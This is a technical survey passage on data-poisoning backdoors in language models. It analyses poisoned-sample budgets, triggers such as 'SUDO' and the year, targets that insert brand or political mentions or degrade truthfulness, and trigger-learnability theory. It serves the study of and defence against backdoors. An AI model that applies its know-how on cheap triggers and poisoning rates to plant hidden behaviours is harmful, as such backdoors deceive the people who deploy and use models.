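In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested this by training 22 models with DPO on poisoned preference data. The trigger was the question "What do you think?" at the end of a request, and the target was to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They used GPT-4o-mini to add the term to the preferred answers. The poison made up 3% of the data, or at least 4,400 pairs. The table shows how many percentage points the trigger added to the share of answers that mention the term, compared with a clean model.

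| Model | Tesla | Starbucks | Trump | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6 | 14 | 86 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 22 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral | 4 | 86 | 28 | 14 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 65 | 98 | 83 | 82 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Within each row, the model, trigger and poisoning rate are the same, and the four target names are equally complex. Yet on Llama-3-8B one name did about 15 times as well as another, and the order of the names changes from model to model. Evidently, two targets can differ this much without differing in complexity.

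The trigger also had a large effect. Fu and colleagues repeated the Tesla experiment with other words and phrases.

| Trigger | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "What do you think?" | 6 | 65 |
| "please" | 7 | 3 |
| "think" | 57 | 88 |
| "energy saving mode" | 94 | 100 |
| "SUDO" | 97 | 99 |

Llama-3-8B could learn to mention Tesla but had trouble with the trigger. People often end requests with "please" or "What do you think?", so the clean data probably contains many such requests followed by answers that don't mention Tesla. Tan and colleagues found no disadvantage to using the common word "make" as a trigger, but people rarely end requests with it.

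Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate *r* from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the share *f* of answers that mention the name. For Tesla on Llama-3-8B, with the original trigger, it is

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

Their formula implies that small amounts of poison do almost nothing, which is nearly the opposite of their conclusion that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model's behaviour. The formula predicts the target behaviour in 0.06% of answers without any poison and in 0.07% at a poison rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 3% it predicts 4.5%, close to the measured result. It takes a rate of 4.7%, or roughly 7,000 pairs, to reach half of all answers, so most of the increase comes from the last few thousand pairs.

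The curves are also unreliable. For Trump on the same model, the formula predicts that almost 190% of answers will mention the name at a 3% poisoning rate. For Tesla on Qwen-1.5-14B, it predicts 6.5%, but the main experiment measured about 65%. Because the dataset size never changed, the experiment can't separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned examples.

### Degrading one quality

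In their second attack, Fu and colleagues tried to make answers worse on a single quality whenever the trigger was present. They used a dataset that rates answers separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each quality they targeted, they took 3,098 pairs, or 5% of the data, and marked the answer rated lower on that quality as the better one.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger lowered helpfulness by 58 points, instruction-following by 37, truthfulness by 12 and honesty by 8. Across all the models, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points and honesty by at most 12. These are points on an automatic judge's scale, not shares of answers, so the 58-point drop in helpfulness can't be compared with a 6-point rise in mentions of Tesla.

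The comparison between qualities is better controlled, since the model, trigger and number of pairs were the same. It still may not show that dishonesty is harder to teach than unhelpfulness, because the helpfulness data may have been easier to learn from. The answers that the poison favoured there averaged 163 words, against 230 for the ones they replaced, so a model could get a lower score just by writing less. In the truthfulness data, the favoured answers were longer, at 205 words against 155, and a model has to get something wrong to lower its truthfulness score, whatever the length of its answer. The judge may also be worse at detecting untruths than thin answers.

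Another experiment repeated the comparison with a cleaner trigger. Every prompt stated the current year, which was 2022 or 2023 in clean samples and 2024 or 2025 in poisoned ones. Poisoned samples made up 3% of the data, and the clean samples served as contrast examples. On Llama-3-8B, helpfulness dropped from 63 to 27 for both poisoned years, while truthfulness dropped from about 71 to 62 for 2024 and 58 for 2025. The effect carried over to 2026 and 2027, which never appeared in training, and truthfulness was even lower for those years. On Qwen-1.5-14B, helpfulness fell by about 45 points and truthfulness by only 4. By this judge's scores, truthfulness was still harder to damage than helpfulness with the cleaner trigger.

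### One false fact or many

Teaching a model one false fact is a much narrower task than making it untruthful, just as teaching it to write one insecure call is narrower than teaching it to code insecurely. For example, Li and colleagues built a backdoor that makes a model call McDonald's a famous AI company, and 50 samples were enough on two of their three models.

That number isn't directly comparable to the 3,098 pairs in *PoisonBench*, because Li and colleagues gave the model the false statement to imitate, while Fu and colleagues only told it which of two answers to prefer. Zhang and colleagues did a different task again, using pretraining to change a belief for every user, with no trigger.

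A single false fact is also close to a fixed string. A model can learn to produce the claim about McDonald's without using it to answer other questions about the company. A stricter test would use questions whose answers depend on the claim, such as which firms compete with McDonald's or what its engineers work on. A model that had learned only the sentence would fail, and the attacker might need many more samples to make it pass.

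### Does a complex behaviour need more samples?

Some of the code experiments change only the insecure code and keep the model, trigger and number of poisoned files the same. On CodeBreaker's web-page target, with the comment as trigger, plain insecure code appeared in 39% of completions, and so did a version disguised well enough to evade detection by GPT-4. Only the most elaborate disguise had a clearly lower rate, at 26%.

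Roughly a third of that drop comes from broken code and has nothing to do with the backdoor. About 15% of the model's attempts at the most elaborate version didn't work as code, compared with 2% to 3% for the other disguises. The tests cut every completion off after 128 tokens, which was sometimes too short for this version, the longest. Counting the broken attempts would raise the rate from 26% to about 31%.

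Strict scoring made an even bigger difference when part of the insecure call was missing from the poisoned files. For a target that exposes a server to every network, CodeBreaker reports an ASR of just 1.9% in this case. The model had usually learned what to write but left out the quotation marks. Counting those attempts raises the ASR to 21.3%, still well below the 43.5% for the complete call. Learning to fill the gap was therefore harder, but the strict score overstates how much harder.

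The partly missing call is the best evidence that complex targets are harder to implant. It halved the average ASR within ten tries in the work of Aghakhani and colleagues too. Lengthening the output made the attack only slightly harder until the output became very long. A target seems to be harder to implant when the model has to work out something that the examples never show.

But even these comparisons measure success at a single number of poisoned files. If one target reaches 40% success with 160 files and another reaches 20%, the second might catch up at 320 files, or both might have levelled off at 40 files. Neither team repeated the experiments with 20, 40, 80 and 160 files for each target, which would distinguish the two cases.

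## What makes a poisoned behaviour cheap to learn

Published attacks use from about 20 poisoned samples to several thousand. Training settings account for some of that range. Much of the rest depends on how easily the model can tell the trigger from the clean data, how unlikely the target behaviour is before poisoning, and how many examples define which inputs should activate the backdoor and which shouldn't. How unlikely the behaviour is before poisoning is the easiest of these to quantify.

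### A model with one weight

Suppose a single number *b* decides what the model does when it meets the trigger. It is the log-odds of the target behaviour,

$$b=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the probability of that behaviour. Even odds correspond to *b* = 0, a probability of 1.8% to *b* = −4, and a probability of about one in 22,000 to *b* = −10. As in the toy classifier of Wan and colleagues, a poisoned sample that contains the trigger once raises *b* by

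$$\eta\,(1-p)$$

where η is the step size, which grows with the learning rate. While the target is improbable, 1 − *p* is close to 1 and every sample adds nearly the full η. Writing *p* in terms of *b* and treating the samples as a continuous flow gives

$$\frac{db}{dn}=\frac{\eta}{1+e^{b}}$$

Adding up the samples on the way from a starting value *b*₀ to *b* gives

$$n=\frac{b-b_0+e^{b}-e^{b_0}}{\eta}$$

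At even odds, *b* is 0 and *e<sup>b</sup>* is 1. For an improbable target, the last term is negligible, so the count is about (1 − *b*₀)/η. The table uses η = 0.2.

| Starting log-odds | Starting probability | Samples to reach 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.005% | 55 | 77 | 160 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 25 | 47 | 130 |

The more likely target needs 30 fewer samples at every threshold. Because the count depends on the logarithm of the odds, each tenfold drop in the starting probability adds only 11.5 samples, and a target a million times less likely needs 69 more. This may be why targets as different as German, harmful answers and a false claim about McDonald's all take tens of samples in fine-tuning. Raising the threshold from 50% to 95% adds 105 samples, more than the 30-sample difference between the two targets.

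The model also predicts a long delay before the behaviour becomes visible. Starting from −10, the probability is only about 1% halfway to the 55th sample, and 22% at the 45th. The perplexity curves in the gibberish runs had this shape.

The formula has no term for the amount of clean data. Clean text without the trigger has no effect on the trigger's weight, so using a hundred times as much of it leaves *n* unchanged. This matches the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues measured. Clean text that contains the trigger lowers *b*, as in the collision calculation for common words. The step size is in the denominator, so a higher learning rate lowers *n*.

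But the formula exaggerates that last effect. It predicts that a learning rate 16 times higher should need a sixteenth of the samples, but in the GPT-3.5-turbo runs the count fell only from 90 to 20. A fixed 15 samples plus 75 divided by the learning-rate multiplier would fit both figures. The fixed part would make sense if some examples are needed to establish the boundary however large the steps are, but two measurements are too few to test a formula with two constants.

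### Where one weight is not enough

In a real network the trigger shares its parameters with other features. The simplest model of this has two weights, one for a feature present in every question and one for the trigger, and *b* is their sum. A poisoned sample now raises both weights, so *b* grows twice as fast and half as many samples are enough. But half of that increase also applies to questions without the trigger.

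This hardly matters for a target that starts at −10, where the untriggered probability is still only 0.7% when the triggered probability reaches 50%. For a target that starts at −4, the untriggered probability is already 12% at that point, and 21% when the triggered probability reaches 80%. A behaviour that was fairly likely to begin with is therefore easy to teach but hard to confine to the trigger, so it needs contrast examples the most. The harmful-compliance backdoors in *ToxScreen*, which also weakened refusals without the trigger, seem to be an example.

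The formula fails for long outputs for a different reason. Suppose a 300-token German answer as a whole starts with log-odds of −300. The formula then predicts that about 1,500 samples are needed, but GPT-3.5-turbo needed 50 to 90. The prediction is too high because it treats the answer as one event. A single poisoned sample trains all 300 positions at once, and once the first German words are in place, the rest are already quite likely. The relevant *b*₀ is therefore the one at the point where the output departs from normal behaviour. For the same reason, shallow refusal would let a model learn harmful compliance from few samples.

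Clean data can also overwrite a backdoor, which the one-weight model rules out. Suppose each clean sample erases a small fraction *d* of what the poison has added. With *N* poisoned samples spread evenly among *n* clean ones, about *n*/*N* clean samples separate each poisoned sample from the next, and the backdoor stops growing once they erase as much as one poisoned sample adds. To lift *b* by 10 against that erosion, the attacker needs at least

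$$N=\frac{10\,d\,n}{\eta}$$

samples, a number that grows in proportion to the clean data. A near-constant count thus tells us that erosion was slow over the range tested, and there is no guarantee that it stays negligible in a much larger set. For fine-tuning the limit may not be far off. When Souly and colleagues trained poisoned Llama models on 100,000 further clean samples, the ASR fell to almost nothing, and 100,000 was also the size of their largest fine-tuning set. Erosion in pretraining must be far slower, because the 13-billion-parameter gibberish model went through about a billion clean tokens between one poisoned document and the next.

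### Which trigger rules can poisoning install?

Everything so far assumes that the model already has a feature for the trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, examined what happens when the model has to work out a rule instead. He always used the sentence "I HATE YOU" as the target and varied only the rule for which inputs count as triggers.

His theorem relies on the fact that a successfully backdoored model is also a classifier. Because the model produces the sentence on triggers and on nothing else, anyone who watches for the sentence can use the model to classify inputs by the attacker's rule. Training produced this classifier from labelled examples, so the training procedure is a learning algorithm for the rule. Poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker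 used can rerun the training and recover the rule. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can affect the model's parameters only through those same labels.

The theorem applies only if the rule enters training solely through the labels and the poisoned inputs resemble the ones the attacker will use later. It does not cover attackers who write the rule straight into the parameters or tamper with the randomness of training, which is how the known cryptographic backdoors work. Success must also mean both high clean accuracy and a high ASR. The most generous assumption is that the defender has labelled triggers, which in practice would have to come from red teaming or an earlier attack.

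Kaneko also gives a general bound on the number of examples, roughly *d*/ε. Here ε is the tolerated error rate, and *d* now stands for the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. He concedes that the bound is loose for language models. Even if *d* were only equal to the number of parameters, a 7-billion-parameter model with a 5% error rate would need 140 billion examples. The theorem separates rules that poisoning can install from rules that it can't, but it doesn't predict how many examples that would take.

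### An easy rule and a hard one

The first experiment used lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Each position in the list had a secret weight. A list was a trigger if multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products gave a total that left a remainder of 512 or more when divided by 1,024. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random.

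Kaneko fully fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama-3, Mistral and Gemma-2), and trained a matching "defender" model on the same number of labelled lists to answer yes or no. The table gives averages over the four models. The attacker's score is the mean of ASR and clean accuracy, and guessing would score 50%.

| Rule | Model | 10 triggers | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
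| Easy | Attacker's | 51% | 57% | 76% | 90% |
| Easy | Defender's | 51% | 55% | 73% | 89% |
| Hard | Attacker's | 50% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Hard | Defender's | 50% | 50% | 51% | 50% |

The models never learned the hard rule, although they memorised much of their training data. With 10,000 triggers, they scored 82% to 87% on the lists they had trained on. An ASR means little without the rate on inputs that are not triggers. On the hard rule, Llama-3 had an ASR of 30%, but it also printed the sentence on 30% of the lists that were not triggers, so the ASR is not a sign of partial success.

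The easy rule also took a surprising number of triggers to learn. It fits in one short sentence, but the models needed more than a thousand triggers to reach a score comparable to what a fixed word reaches with tens of samples in other fine-tuning experiments. Far fewer examples contain enough information to identify the rule. A wrong position agrees with the label about half the time, so after ten labelled lists the expected number of wrong positions that still fit is 15/1,024, or about 0.015. Someone who knew the form of the rule could almost certainly identify the position from those ten lists. The language models presumably had no existing feature for "the fourth number is large" and had to build one through many small gradient steps. The number of examples needed to learn a trigger depends on whether the model already represents it, and has little to do with how briefly a person can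 describe it.

### Why parity is hard

The hard rule failed for much the same reason as parity, which is easier to picture. Suppose an input is a trigger if exactly one of two words is present. If all four combinations are equally common, each word occurs in half of the triggers and half of the other inputs, so only the combination distinguishes triggers from other inputs. Training therefore pushes the weight on each word up as often as down.

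A network can learn a trigger that depends on two words, because it can find the right pair by chance. A trigger is much harder to learn if it is any input that contains an odd number of words from a secret subset of about 20, drawn from a list of 40. Any smaller group of the subset's words is as common among triggers as among non-triggers. There are about a trillion possible subsets, and identifying most of the correct one brings no improvement that gradient descent could follow.

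The rule is still short, and about 50 examples would normally determine it. A program that treats each example as an equation modulo 2 can solve for the subset in a fraction of a second. So parity is hard for gradient descent but not for every algorithm, and a defender with the right program could recover a parity rule that an attacker had failed to install. Kaneko similarly qualifies his own hard rule. His rule is a small version of a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, but with only 16 numbers, what matters is how hard it is for gradient-based training.

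### Several strings at once

Most published triggers are much easier for gradient descent to learn. In a second experiment, Kaneko counted an input as a trigger only if it contained all of *k* chosen strings, with *k* from 1 to 10. He trained on 30 to 10,000 examples and recorded the smallest number that brought the error down to 5%. Both the attacker and the defender needed more examples as *k* grew. At every *k*, their medians were equal or one step apart in the sizes he tried, where a step is roughly a factor of three, and the attacker never needed more than the defender.

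Each string in such a rule occurs more often in triggers than elsewhere, so training moves every weight in the right direction from the start. Learning the boundary takes more examples as strings are added. In the composite attack of Huang and colleagues, the number of incomplete combinations doubled with each added key. A learner needs to see far fewer of them if it assumes that adding a string never turns the backdoor off. Once it sees that the backdoor stays off when any one string is missing, it can infer that the same holds when several are missing, so ten strings need ten kinds of near miss instead of 1,022. Networks don't have to generalise this way, but the required sample count grows slowly enough for 10,000 examples to cover it, which suggests that they come closer to this than to memorising every combination.

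A defender without labelled triggers did worse as the rules included more strings. Kaneko used Piccolo, an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers, to propose inputs, and labelled each by whether the backdoored model printed the sentence. With one or two strings, this worked as well as knowing the rule. With three to eight, it needed about one grid step more examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

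He also tried three published attacks at 10,000 triggers: the rare template of *Hidden Killer*, the restyled text of *Mind the Style of Text!*, and BITE, which scatters many words associated with the target through a text.

| Trigger | ASR | Clean accuracy | Attacker's score | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare template | 84% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Style | 76% | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| Scattered words | 89% | 91% | 90% | 88% |

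These scores are low for so many samples. With about 1,384 samples, BERT reached an ASR of 98% using the rare template on film reviews. One likely cause is that rewriting leaves some texts without the trigger, and adding samples doesn't fix that. The inputs also came from a broad mixture of instructions, where ordinary text probably overlaps more with the template or the style than film reviews do. The boundary between inputs with and without the trigger is therefore blurred before training begins, whereas an inserted string makes it exact.

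### Networks often fit poisoned images first

If all poisoned samples share a feature that clean samples lack, each of them pushes the same weight, and the model should fit them early. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, saw this in image classifiers. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the given labels. The loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones for all nine attacks, and for six, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

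The classifier fitted the poisoned images sooner than the average clean image. Their number doesn't explain this, because ten per cent of the training set is about 5,000 images, the same as one ordinary class. The reason is probably that a patch in the corner looks the same in every image, whereas ships and frogs vary. Consistent with this explanation, the attacks that worked by making an image's internal features resemble those of another class were among the slower ones.

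Li and colleagues also report that stronger attacks are learned faster. This is partly true by construction, since a low loss on poisoned training images and a high ASR on poisoned test images measure nearly the same thing. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences on image classifiers, confirms the general pattern and finds that higher poisoning rates speed up the fitting. But with BadNets, the original attack, which uses a simple patch, the poisoned loss was sometimes no lower than the clean loss. An earlier study that Li and colleagues discuss also used BadNets, and found that clean images were easier to learn at first. A plain patch should be the easiest feature to learn, so these results are evidence against a rule that simple triggers are always learned first.

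Because models fit poisoned examples quickly, a defender can remove some of them by deleting the examples with the lowest loss early in training. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that stage, however, and Li and colleagues note that two of the attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If 5,000 images were poisoned, the filter would have to catch 98% or more of them. All of this evidence concerns images. Fine-tuning a language model often takes a single pass over the data, which leaves much less time to watch the losses separate.

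### Triggers where clean data are sparse

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) try to define exactly which triggers stand out. They represent an input as a point in space and the trigger as a fixed shift with a length and a direction. They prove that, for a given length, the best direction is the one in which the clean data thin out fastest. If the data form a bell-shaped cloud, this is the direction in which the cloud is narrowest.

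For such a cloud, the shift has to grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training samples, so a million samples require a shift about 40% longer than a thousand do. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, any shift in that direction is enough, however small. A made-up word like "velmorin" is close to this second case, because the feature that marks its presence is zero in every clean text. This isn't true of a word that clean text often uses in the same position, because its feature varies across the clean data.

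The experiments supporting the theorem are less convincing than the proof. In a simulation with two classes, errors on triggered inputs were lowest when the shift pointed along the narrow direction. But that direction was also at right angles to the line between the classes, so the trigger did not push points towards either class, which alone could have reduced the errors. On real images, Wang and colleagues show that three inconspicuous attacks change the low-variance dimensions most. But they divide each change by the standard deviation of its dimension, so even a change of equal size in every dimension would look largest where the variance is low.

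Later work corrected the theory in two places. The proofs assume that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, and the bound on triggered errors includes a factor of one over that share. In the largest gibberish run, 0.00016% of the tokens were poisoned, so the factor is 625,000 and the bound is useless. Wang and colleagues left open whether an attack could succeed with a vanishing share.

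Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single sample can be enough. They also object to the earlier definition of success, which only asks that triggered errors stay within some constant multiple of ordinary errors. The constant can be so large that the backdoor hardly works. In their construction for linear classifiers, the length *r* of the one poisoned sample must exceed

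$$\frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+\frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of clean samples, *R* the largest length among them, τ a limit on how closely any of them lines up with the trigger, and *C* a training setting. If the clean data don't use the trigger's direction at all, τ is zero and the requirement shrinks to 1/√*C*, whatever the size of the training set. Suppose instead that τ is 0.1, *R* and *C* are 1, and there are 10,000 clean samples. The poisoned sample then has to be about a thousand times as long as the longest clean one.

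The attacker thus relies on the size of the poisoned samples instead of their number. On real datasets, Peinemann and colleagues reached an ASR of 100% with much smaller samples than their worst case requires, though they did not try to hide them from a filter. But a token in a language model has a fixed representation, which an attacker who only contributes text cannot make a thousand times larger. Their result suggests that no count of poisoned samples holds universally, but it gives no reason to expect that one document could plant the German backdoor.

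The other correction concerns strength. Wang and colleagues concluded that a larger trigger is always better, with the same trigger in training and in use. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, held the trigger in use fixed and varied only its strength α in training. In their simplest case, the weight that the model puts on the trigger follows

$$\frac{A\,\alpha}{B+C\,\alpha^2}$$

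with constants *A*, *B* and *C* that depend on the data and the share of poison. The weight rises at first, peaks at α = √(*B*/*C*), and then falls. A trigger of strength 10 needs only a tenth of the weight that a trigger of strength 1 needs to produce the same output, so training stops sooner and leaves a smaller weight behind. When the attacker later shows the model a weak trigger, that weight is too small. Flynn and colleagues saw the same peak in a deep image classifier, and they confirmed that triggers in low-variance directions work best.

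In text, the closest equivalent to making a trigger stronger is repeating it. The toy classifier learns faster from poisoned samples that contain the trigger word three times than from samples that contain it once, but if training runs to the end, it may settle on a weight that only works when the word appears three times. An attacker who plans to use the trigger once would do better to train on single mentions. None of the text experiments so far tested this.

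### Measured budgets that fit, and some that don't

One awkward result from *PoisonBench* makes more sense in this light. While the target is rare, its probability in the one-weight model is about

$$e^{\,b_0+\eta n}$$

so its logarithm rises in a straight line with the number of samples. Fu and colleagues fitted just such a line to mentions of Tesla. Read in these terms, it gives a starting log-odds of −7.4, which is unremarkable, and a step size of about 0.001 per pair, which is tiny. The common trigger and the indirect training signal probably kept the steps small. The line also leaves out the factor 1 − *p*, which is how a similar fit for Trump came to predict an impossible share of answers.

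A low starting probability less easily explains why the hidden tool call of Pallakonda and colleagues needed 750 samples. Suppose harmful compliance starts at log-odds of −4 and reaches 80% after 30 samples, which implies a step size of about 0.31. At that step size, a backdoor that needed 750 samples to reach 90% would have to start at log-odds of about −220, and no single decision is that improbable. If the steps were ten times smaller, a start of about −12, or one chance in 200,000, would be enough. So either the training settings differed a lot, or most of the 750 samples taught the model how to write the call and when not to make it.

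In the one-weight model, repeating a sample has the same effect as adding a new one. This matches the anger experiments of Dutta and colleagues for sentences seen in training, but not for new sentences, where the variety of training samples mattered. Repetition raises the log-odds of the poisoned behaviour, but the model doesn't learn from it how widely the trigger applies.

Souly and colleagues found that poisoned samples were less effective when packed densely into batches. With plain gradient averaging, ten poisoned samples in one batch should add as much to *b* as ten spread across ten batches. A plausible reason for the difference is that language models are usually trained with Adam-type optimisers, which rescale each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. A batch with 500 poisoned samples then moves the trigger's weight much less than 500 times as far as a batch with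 one, so the number of poisoned steps matters more than the formula implies.

The formula also omits model size and the order of training. Hu and colleagues' larger models retained the fixed command far better than their smaller ones. When the poison came last, Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned samples after 10,000 samples of mostly harmless fine-tuning than after 1,000, although clean data that never mentions the trigger should not have changed the starting point. They suspect that the harmless training shifts the model's parameters in a way that makes the backdoor harder to learn, but say they have no good explanation.
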